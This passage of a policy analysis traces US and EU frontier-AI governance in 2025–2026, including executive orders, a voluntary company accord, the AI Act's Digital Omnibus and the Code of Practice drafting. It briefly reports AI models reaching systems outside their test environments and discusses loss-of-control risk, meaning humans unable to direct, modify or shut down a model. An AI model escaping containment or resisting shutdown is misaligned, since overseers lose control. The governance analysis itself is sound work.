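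Loss of control has a clearer place here than in Order 14409, which is limited to cyber capabilities. This is probably because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed during 2026 that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Frontier-risk experts had predicted this kind of event, and within weeks the word "alignment" appeared in a document the president signed.

The accord also includes outside assessment, which the Future of Life Institute had failed to get into the AI Act. But the companies only promise this assessment, and each hires its own auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting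 responsibility". The accord does leave open the possibility that governments will later turn its measures into law.

The accord had no deadlines at first, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. As Stan notes, no deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had audited a model.

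### Who regained influence

Security officials gained the most. The NSA director decides which models the framework covers, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that follows up on the accord. CAISI, which frontier-risk experts had helped create, tests models and coordinates with other agencies, but under Order 14409 NIST has only a consulting role. Within two weeks of the order, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that AI safety in the broader sense was not central to it. A presidential memorandum on national security followed on 6 June, and Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats the order and the memorandum together as a more cautious, custodial approach.

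Company leaders had the second most influence. They negotiated the length of the review, received the framework that the public has not seen, and signed the accord. Their influence had limits, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed, and they did not all want the same thing.

Independent experts regained much less. Officials adopted several of their ideas, including testing before release, outside audits and attention to alignment, but gave the experts few of the institutional posts that, in Haas's theory, make influence last. Some experts may have joined CAISI or may go on to work for the companies' auditors, but neither the order nor the accord reserves a role for people independent of both the government and developers. In Europe, by contrast, members of the Scientific Panel are barred from having ties to AI providers.

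Stricter rules also had political support within Trump's own movement. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures urged him to make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute this to the movement's distrust of Silicon Valley. With Trump's poll numbers falling, Frazier and Rozenshtein thought he might soon try AI populism himself.

### The argument over pacing

The most ambitious demands in 2026 came from employees of AI companies. On 28 July more than 1,100 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried that AI systems increasingly do the research behind their own successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to check. The signatories have expertise that officials lack, and their request for limits on their own employers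 is some evidence that their concern is sincere. However, because they work for the regulated companies, they are not independent in the way Haas's ocean or ozone scientists were.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

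Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies bending regulation to their own advantage. He had made the charge before. The law firm Jones Walker quotes him in October 2025 accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". The serious argument behind the charge is that audits and assessments cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, so the leading developers could gain from rules that keep rivals out. Those developers also know more about the technology than officials do, and could steer the standards towards what they already do.

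The charge that AI developers would write their own rules applies more to the accord that Sacks praised than to Amodei's plan. The plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs and place outside evaluators in its offices. Under the accord, the companies meet to develop the standards, hire the auditors and answer to their own boards. Regulatory capture is still a reason to involve independent experts, and not only company leaders, in writing any law.

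### Bills in Congress

Only a statute could give these arrangements the protection that the AI Act has, and Congress has not passed one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that members had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but the full House had voted on none of them by 17 September.

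By early December three stronger proposals were circulating. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, blocked releases and limits on the pace of development | Democrats and one Republican |
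| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence before any release | A Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations without binding federal safety standards | A Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act would put some proposals from the pacing debate into law by letting CAISI limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues infer that CAISI could also forbid fully automated AI research. They see a serious weakness in the bill's 18-month delay for most measures. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

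Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the chances of a vote, but passing or repealing a law will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and if Trump vetoed one, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Deadlock left the United States without a statute in 2023 and could do so again, even though the bills are now far more detailed.

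### What had returned by December 2026

The four meanings of influence give different answers to the question of what the United States restored.

| Meaning | Before the revocation | After the 2025 changes | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the rules | A duty to report on the largest models | No such duty | A voluntary, unpublished framework and a voluntary accord |
| Institutions | A small AI Safety Institute | CAISI, with similar tests and new political tasks | CAISI with more testing agreements, and a leading role for the NSA |
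| Access | A formal place for outside evaluators in some consultations | Little support in the White House | Mainly security officials and company leaders |
| Conduct | Two companies promise early access | The two agreements continue | Five companies have agreements, and government pressure has restricted major releases |

The content of the rules has recovered least, because no federal rule has replaced the reporting duty. Measured by tests and agreements, institutions are stronger than in January 2025, but experts on loss of control have less say in them than experts on hacking. Policymakers are again considering frontier risk, but the people who first raised it have regained less access. The effect on company conduct is greater than before, since Anthropic would not have switched off Fable 5 for every customer without government intervention.

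This recovery came without a change of president or a new statute, which is strong evidence that events can revive a policy. It is unclear how long the recovery will last. Biden's order survived for less than 15 months, and Trump's had been in force for six months when the companies agreed on their first deadlines. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made". Trump or a successor could revoke Order 14409 with one signature, which would remove the framework's basis, and the companies could abandon the accord without anyone's approval.

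## Whether the European rules survived being reopened

In July 2025 the European Commission refused companies' request to pause the AI Act. Four months later it proposed changing the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal is the most direct test so far of whether binding law protects the systemic-risk regime, because it gave opponents of any part of the Act a bill they could amend while European leaders were worried about competitiveness.

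The final law postponed or narrowed many of the rules for high-risk systems. It did not change the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 or the computing threshold, and it gave the AI Office more authority. But there is little sign that anyone with influence over the bill tried to cut those duties, so their survival is weaker evidence for the binding-law view than it first appears.

### From proposal to law in eight months

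The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. The Council agreed on its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), which also warned that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations. Five days later, the two parliamentary committees in charge approved a joint report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*). The full Parliament backed its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

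Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but did not reach a political agreement until 7 May. A legal briefing on Mondaq attributes the delay to a disagreement over products that EU safety law already covers. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

Parliament's majority was smaller in June, with 423 members in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining. The totals do not show whether those who abstained thought the deal gave companies too much or too little. Parliament had asked for lighter treatment of AI in every kind of regulated product but got it only for machinery, and digital-rights groups thought even that exemption went too far.

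### What changed and what did not

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk because of how people use it, for example in hiring or policing, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. The table sorts the main changes by effect. Its old and new deadlines come from a comparison by the law firm Cooley, and everything else in it comes from the final text.

| Effect | Rule | Change |
|---|---|---|
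| Delayed | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing | From 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Delayed | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | From 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |
| Delayed | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2026 |
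| Weakened | AI in machinery | Most of the Act no longer applies directly; the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Weakened | Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Companies must support it but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level |
| Weakened | Definition of a safety component | Excludes functions that only assist users or improve performance, unless a failure would endanger people |
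| Weakened | Public register of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Providers enter less information |
| Left alone | Articles 51 to 55, on general-purpose models | Same threshold, same duties |
| Left alone | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models | Began on 2 August 2026, as planned |
| Strengthened | Prohibited practices | From 2 December 2026, a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent |
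| Strengthened | The AI Office | Exclusive authority over more AI systems, with powers to inspect and fine |

Articles 51 to 56 contain the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Omnibus amended only one paragraph in these articles, Article 56(6), which concerns codes of practice. Under the original Act, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU (European Union, 2024). The Omnibus removed this power. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the EU reasoned that codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

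The same paragraph now makes the Commission alone responsible for judging whether a code is adequate, a decision it used to share with the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Cooley lists Articles 51 to 56 among the provisions that did not change. Cooley is correct about companies' obligations but overlooks a small transfer of control over the Code of Practice from governments to the Commission.

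### The AI Office's new authority

Most of the AI Office's new authority is over AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot. The Commission already had exclusive authority over general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gives the AI Office exclusive authority over a system if the same provider developed both the system and the model it runs on, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

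The rule also applies when two companies in the same group developed the model and the system. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an analysis by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, attributes this extension to the Council, since the Commission had proposed covering only a single provider. Without it, a developer might have avoided the AI Office's supervision by putting its chatbot in a subsidiary. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

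There are several exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They also still supervise most businesses that use someone else's system. For example, an employer that screened job applicants with ChatGPT would answer to a national authority, while OpenAI would answer to the AI Office.

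For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its data, question its staff and seal its records. It can also make a company's promises legally binding and impose fines and daily penalties. It cannot use these powers to enforce Article 55 directly, because the Act has separate enforcement rules for models. But it may use what it collects for any purpose under the Act, so evidence from an inspection of a chatbot could presumably support a case about the model behind it.

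The AI Office's new authority also brings more work. It must receive reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems under its authority, arrange assessments of some of those systems before release, and answer national authorities' requests for action within four months. The Omnibus entitles it to "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the law does not guarantee any particular number of staff. If the office's budget does not grow, supervising chatbots and online platforms could take specialists away from systemic risk, which would be policy drift caused by a law that expanded the office's formal powers.

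### Why the high-risk rules gave way

The official reason for the delay was that companies lacked the means to comply. The harmonised standards for high-risk AI, which are technical specifications a company can follow to show that its product meets EU law, were late. Member states had also been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Neither problem affected the systemic-risk duties. The Code of Practice had been available to companies since July 2025, and the European Commission cited it in the Omnibus proposal as one of the measures that clarified the Act. The Commission also supervises the models directly, so it did not need to wait for national authorities.

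The Commission's original plan suggests that this reason was sincere. Under that plan, the high-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, so the duties will now apply even if the standards are late again. But missing standards do not explain why legislators also weakened the AI literacy duty or extended small firms' privileges to "small mid-cap" companies, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as having fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

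Timing may also have protected the duties for general-purpose models. These had applied since August 2025, so delaying them would have meant suspending rules that companies already had to follow. But timing is a limited explanation, because legislators weakened the AI literacy duty even though it had applied for six months longer. They also chose not to delay the Commission's powers to enforce the model rules, which had not yet begun. Those powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the first high-risk duties, and legislators could easily have postponed both. Postponing the powers would have weakened Article 55 without changing its wording.

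The two sets of rules also affect different companies. High-risk rules apply to manufacturers, banks, employers and public bodies across the EU, so every government had its own organisations to protect. The systemic-risk duties apply to a few developers, most of them American, with Mistral the best-known European exception. Patashnik and Zelizer's work on American reforms suggests that an industry will fight a law that imposes concentrated costs on it, but most of the companies that bear these costs have no home government in the Council.

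The negotiations fit this explanation, since the main late dispute was about product rules. Before Parliament's March vote, ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, reported many amendments on high-risk AI. Members of two right-wing groups, the Patriots for Europe and the European Conservatives and Reformists, wanted to protect small firms and start-ups. ERTICO was mainly interested in transport, so it may have left out amendments on other subjects. The model rules had European opponents too, including three large governments in 2023 and Mistral in 2025, but by 2026 these opponents seem to have had other priorities.

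Parliament defended parts of the Act. The Commission had wanted to abolish companies' AI literacy duty, and Cuatrecasas credits Parliament with saving a softer version. Parliament and the Council also refused to let providers skip the public register when they considered their own systems exempt, and allowed companies to use sensitive personal data to correct bias only where strictly necessary. They were in a strong position to insist because the original high-risk deadlines would have applied if the talks had failed. Scharpf's joint-decision trap favoured the existing rules here, though it protected mainly the concerns of digital-rights groups.

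None of the changes that Cuatrecasas traces to the Commission, the Council or Parliament would have cut the duties in Article 55, and neither Cooley nor Orrick describes an attempt to cut them. A member of Parliament in committee or a government in the Council could have proposed a cut without it appearing in these summaries, but any such attempt failed, since the final text leaves the duties unchanged. Frontier-risk experts may have lobbied to protect the duties, but without evidence of a serious attempt to cut them, there is little reason to credit that lobbying for their survival.

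The most likely explanation is that missing standards gave legislators a respectable reason to delay the high-risk rules, while few people demanded a delay to Article 55 because few European companies had systemic-risk duties.

### The scandal that changed the text

The Commission's proposal did not include the ban on sexual images made without consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. In the Council of the EU, Spain proposed a new prohibition and Belgium supported its aim in written comments. Parliament included its own version in March 2026. The scandal therefore led to a new binding rule within months, in a bill meant to reduce regulation.

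Claude Mythos Preview had no comparable effect. Anthropic announced it in April, after Parliament and the Council had set their negotiating positions but before they agreed on a text, and the deal did not tighten Article 55. This fits both the events view and the binding-law view. The contrast with Grok suggests European legislators responded more readily to a harm with identifiable victims than to a dangerous capability. The difference may also reflect timing, since the Grok scandal came early enough to shape both negotiating positions.

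### How EU environmental laws fared

The Omnibus is only one case, so a longer record helps to judge how unusual its outcome was. Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, studied environmental laws that politicians had openly wanted to cut between 1992 and 2014. They drew these laws from the Commission's simplification reports and national governments' "hit lists", and selected only those that legislators had later reformed at least once. This gave them 19 laws and 47 reforms.

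Gravey and Jordan compared each version of a law with the previous one. They recorded whether legislators had increased, maintained or reduced the number of policy instruments and the scope and strictness of each. An instrument could be a limit on one pollutant or a duty to publish information. They also recorded changes to each law as a whole.

Legislators had cut 16 of the 19 laws in at least one respect. The three exceptions covered shellfish waters, hazardous substances in electrical equipment, and a scheme for companies' environmental management. Yet cuts were less common than either expansion or no change. Removals made up 12 per cent of the outcomes recorded for the number of instruments, and cuts to scope or strictness were rarer. Cuts were somewhat more common in the 29 reforms that followed open calls for them than in the other 18.

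Individual laws varied widely around the averages. The 2006 Bathing Water Directive dropped 26 instruments, including mandatory values for dissolved oxygen and acidity, and added 10. Between 1984 and 2006, the rules on waste shipments lost four instruments and gained 30.

By this measure, the outcome of the Omnibus was ordinary. Legislators cut the AI Act in some respects, left most of it alone and added new rules, as they had often done with environmental laws. Any particular duty was likely to survive, so Article 55's survival does not show that it had special protection. The EU's demanding procedures may explain the low rate of cuts, which would support the binding-law view in general.

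The comparison is rough. Gravey and Jordan gave every change the same weight, so removing a minor reporting rule counted as much as removing a law's central limit. They also left out laws that politicians had targeted but failed to reform, which probably makes cuts look more common than they were. On the other hand, they studied only legislation. Pollex and Lenschow (2019), in *Many faces of dismantling*, argue that the Commission can change what an environmental law achieves through the measures that implement it, and a study of legislative texts would miss this.

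A second study, Gravey and Jordan's *Policy dismantling at EU level*, examined why there had been so few large cuts, using documents and 17 interviews. Many attempts in the 1990s were largely symbolic. In 1992 Britain listed 37 existing directives and regulations for cuts, while the Commission offered a list of 20 proposals that had not yet become law. Later attempts were more serious, but their supporters usually could not persuade enough governments. Public opposition defeated one of them. More than 500,000 people supported the EU's bird and habitat directives in a Commission consultation, and in December 2016 the Commission declared the directives fit for purpose.

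Article 55 has no proven constituency of that size. It also faces a change that Gravey and Jordan warned about. They found that the Commission, which had long resisted cuts to EU environmental law, had begun to support them. If this continued, they argued, only Parliament and the greener governments would be left to oppose cuts. The Omnibus fits that warning because the Commission started the process. Legislators rejected or softened some of the Commission's proposals but accepted a long delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission did not ask them to weaken Article 55.

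### A test passed, or an easy law to amend

The reading most favourable to the binding-law view is that the systemic-risk regime withstood pressure to weaken it. Companies had asked for a pause, the US government had objected to European rules, and the Commission wanted to reduce burdens. Legislators still kept the duties, the threshold and the enforcement date, and strengthened the AI Office. The slower-decline view implied that they would delay or narrow the duties for the most capable models, and they did neither.

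The delay to the high-risk rules supports the other reading. The original Act took more than three years to pass. The Omnibus took a little over eight months, and it postponed some of the Act's most important duties before they had applied. The EU's legislative procedure is supposed to make law hard to change, but it was not much of an obstacle once the Commission, most governments and a majority in Parliament wanted a delay. Companies also have reason to conclude that asking for a pause can work, even after an initial refusal, and opponents of Article 55 could seek changes to it in the same way.

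Both readings are right about the facts, but together they support only a narrower version of the binding-law view. The law protects the regime from one hostile government or a sudden change of leadership, but much less from a broad shift in opinion across European institutions.

The Omnibus is stronger evidence against the slower-decline view than for entrenchment. The bill was designed to loosen the Act, so a decline should have been visible in it, but it barely tested entrenchment. A harder test would be a Commission proposal to suspend Article 55, backed by France and Germany. The other governments had no occasion during the Omnibus to show whether they would block such a proposal.

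## Whether delegated rule-making kept the experts' aims

The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 55, but the article sets out its four duties in fewer than 150 words. It does not specify which dangers a company should test for or what result should stop a release. The Code of Practice supplies those details in a 40-page safety chapter. Much of what frontier-risk experts had won in 2024 therefore depended on who wrote the Code and who pressured the writers.

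The Code kept the experts' main concerns and added a requirement for outside evaluation that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had failed to get into the AI Act. Rights groups fared worse, and companies won several concessions. The experts who wrote the 2025 text are not guaranteed a role in writing the next one.

### From four duties to forty pages

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice for general-purpose models, and says the codes should identify the type and nature of systemic risks. The Office may invite model providers to help draw up a code. Civil society and independent experts may "support" the process, which is a modest role.

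The Commission gave independent experts a much larger role. In September 2024 it appointed 13 of them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they wrote the text. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three groups on systemic risk. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, is one of the best-known researchers to warn about loss of control over AI. The experts produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, taking comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

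*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company that signs it to first write a framework for managing systemic risks. Before releasing a model, the company must identify the risks, work out how each could lead to harm, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It must then compare the results with limits it set in advance, leaving a safety margin. If a risk is above the limit, the company must reduce it before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale. Before release, it must send the AI Office a report on all of this, including at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

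The main weakness of this procedure is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. It has to justify its limits to the AI Office, but the Code contains no common limit for the Office to check them against. A company could set limits that allow a high level of risk and still follow every step.

Even so, the Code is more demanding than the Act on the dangers that most worry frontier-risk experts. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattack. The Elcano Royal Institute had similarly criticised the Act for paying too little attention to misuse involving biological and chemical weapons. Delegation therefore strengthened the regime in this respect, an outcome not expected under the slower-decline view.

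### How the list of risks changed

Signatories must treat the risks on a mandatory list as systemic. They have more discretion over other risks, so it matters which risks are on the list. The table's sources are DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* for the first draft, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* for the second and third drafts, and the final text itself.

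| Version | Risks on the main list | Risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Discrimination is on the main list |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | "Selected" risks, still including large-scale illegal discrimination | Most others move to a second list, "for consideration" |
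| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Selected risks without discrimination | All on the optional list |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Companies must consider them, then judge whether they are systemic |

The final Code no longer lists automated AI research and discrimination as separate risks, which leaves four of the first draft's six. It covers automated AI research under loss of control, defined as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models. Discrimination is not included under any of the four remaining risks.

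Loss of control was the risk most likely to disappear if the regime was in decline, because nobody can fully measure it. Carey had expected providers to favour risks that engineers can test for, but discrimination dropped off the list even though researchers can measure it by comparing how a model treats different groups. Samwald and colleagues also wrote the precautionary principle into the chapter's preamble, particularly for systemic risks where scientific data is too poor for a complete assessment. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss loss of control as speculative. Around the same time, in June 2025, the Trump administration instead told its testing centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks.

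The events view is no better at explaining why loss of control stayed in the Code. When the experts finished the Code in July 2025, no recent accident had made loss of control a leading news story, and European leaders were talking mainly about competitiveness. It most likely stayed because several of the drafters considered it important and Recital 110 of the Act gave them a legal basis for including it.

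### The case that the Code neglects fundamental rights

Recital 110 also mentions bias, discrimination and threats to privacy, so it cannot explain why only some of its concerns became mandatory. Rights groups attributed the difference to the drafters, who they said had put the priorities of AI safety first and reinterpreted the law to fit them.

Their strongest allies were the politicians who had negotiated the Act. In March 2025 Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told the Commission's vice-president for technology that making the assessment of rights risks voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". The eight signatories included Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish presidency of the Council, and members of Parliament from the centre-right to the Greens. They argued that the drafters had confused what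 puts a model in the systemic-risk class, which is its capabilities or reach, with what its provider must then assess, which is every kind of systemic risk in the Act, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They also cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that only legislators may decide the essential rules of a law.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, had made a more detailed case a week earlier. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT objected that the draft told companies to examine a rights risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. A model used by millions of people can spread an old problem, such as bias in hiring, much more widely than before. Under the draft, its developer could ignore that problem because less advanced models have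 it too.

The drafters' legal answer was that the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The final Code lists this criterion first among the essential characteristics of such a risk. Their practical answer was that the optional risks, though serious, were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and they named EU legislation on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

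The drafters never fully answered CDT's reply to the practical argument. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to AI systems, and a product built on a powerful model can fall outside the high-risk category. The law on online platforms requires a risk assessment only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the law on digital markets requires no assessment of rights. A small company that builds a product on a faulty model often cannot correct the fault. AI Now and its co-signatories had made this last point about the Act itself.

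The legal argument is more evenly balanced. The negotiators know what they intended, but the definition they agreed to includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", and their letter quotes only the text after those words. Their reading also makes the phrase almost redundant. But the drafters' own test does not clearly exclude discrimination, because bias that grows with capability could meet it. CDT cites research in which larger language models handled African American English better than smaller ones but also showed more bias against its speakers.

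*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025), co-written by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, directs a similar criticism at the Act. In finance, they point out, systemic risk means that one failure spreads through connected institutions, and the links of the bank where it starts may matter more than its size. A modest model that many employers use could therefore do systemic harm. On this account, the drafters read the definition correctly, but legislators should change it.

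The final text partly met the rights groups' demands. Companies must now compile a list of possible systemic risks from five broad types, including fundamental rights, and the examples they must draw on include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. They then decide which risks count as systemic. For risks outside the main four, they may use a looser standard where measurable capability levels do not suit the risk. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the March letter, welcomed the result as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about how companies would apply it.

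The Grok scandal soon gave the rights groups a good argument. It led legislators to ban systems that make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. In April 2025 a coalition of organisations had protested, in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), that the third draft made measures against such images voluntary. Hacker and colleagues call the scandal a nearly perfect example of systemic risk from combining a model with a large platform. Grok's developer, xAI, had signed the Code's safety chapter, but the Code allowed it to conclude, if it considered the risk at all, that the risk was not systemic.

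### How external evaluation survived

The Act allows a company to evaluate its own model, even though the company has an interest in a reassuring result. During the drafting of the Code, outside evaluation became one of the clearest tests of whether companies could weaken a safety measure they disliked.

The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made external assessment a separate commitment. Accounts of the third draft differ. CDT thought it strengthened the duty because it asked for independent assessments throughout a model's life, starting before release. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act*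 (2025) described third-party evaluation as narrower and mentioned a grace period until November 2025. These accounts could both be accurate if the draft made the duty firmer but applied it to fewer cases.

Someone at a non-profit that works on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, though less than the copyright rules. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that dropping the requirement had been discussed, but the final version of the code kept it.

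The final Code requires both the company's own staff and qualified external evaluators to test a model. The external evaluators may not depend on the company financially, and the company must give them enough time, information and computing power. The Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company must also let them test a version with the fewest safeguards, where one exists, to see what the model can do. After release, it must give other independent evaluators free access to the model, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days.

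One of the two exceptions lets a company skip the outside evaluation for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must show that the new model raises no materially different danger and scores at most slightly higher on relevant tests. The earlier model can be any that was on the market before the Code was published, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. This exception should rarely help the developer of a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors, but it could exempt a series of small upgrades.

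The second exception applies when a company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The search must start early, and the Code's example of a sufficient effort is a public call open for 20 working days. The company must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. With few qualified evaluators available, a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny might easily qualify for this exception.

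The duty became more precise between the first draft and the last, but the last draft also added ways to avoid it. Compared with the Act, the duty is a considerable gain for frontier-risk experts, and the document containing it needed no vote in Parliament.

Other checks on companies also became weaker. The second draft had listed performance indicators for its measures, which were specific facts that outsiders could use to tell whether a company had kept its promise. The chairs removed all of them from the third draft and told participants not to expect them back, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). CDT also noticed that the second draft encouraged companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports with sensitive parts removed, while the third called for publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce systemic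 risk. The final text keeps that condition and calls only for summaries. The AI Office sees the full documents, but experts who work for neither the Office nor an evaluator have to rely on what companies choose to release.

### The case that companies diluted the text

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German partner LobbyControl investigated the drafting through interviews and leaked lobbying papers. In April 2025 they reported that the large technology companies had captured the process, in contrast to the complaint that AI-safety experts had done so.

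More than 1,000 stakeholders had expressed interest in taking part, and nearly 400 organisations gained approval. Model providers were invited to separate workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies made up almost half of the reported guest list. The other 350 or so organisations did not attend, and sources told the investigators that they never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and could not unmute themselves. Civil-society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, when officials told them that few changes were still possible. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers.

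The best evidence that this access affected the text is that the third draft made "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk. Google and Microsoft had each asked for this change, in identical wording, in papers sent to national governments. On copyright, the second draft's duty to investigate outside datasets became a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about them.

Lobbying did not necessarily cause the changes, because the drafters had their own legal reason for removing discrimination. The political climate may also have contributed, as Benifei suggested to Fortune (2025), and the US government had written to the Commission to oppose the Code. The Code kept its provisions on external evaluation and loss of control despite the companies' objections. Companies seem to have had most success where their wishes matched the drafters' own view of the law.

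Frontier-risk experts and large developers disagree about how strict the rules should be, but in this case both could accept a short list of severe dangers, and rights groups lost out as a result. FLI did not side with the companies. Its head of EU policy, Risto Uuk, told the investigators that the Commission, in trying to be friendly to business, was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Accenture owned the second firm, and the third, a Brussels think tank, had large technology companies as paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised written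 comments, which gave them some opportunity to affect what the chairs read. A public management expert the campaigners consulted said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. The investigation found no passage of the Code that the consultants had altered.

The companies had their greatest leverage at the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote that a few leading American companies had received exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit. They explained that the Code was voluntary and some European officials had come to measure its success by how many large companies signed, so a company could demand changes in return for its signature.

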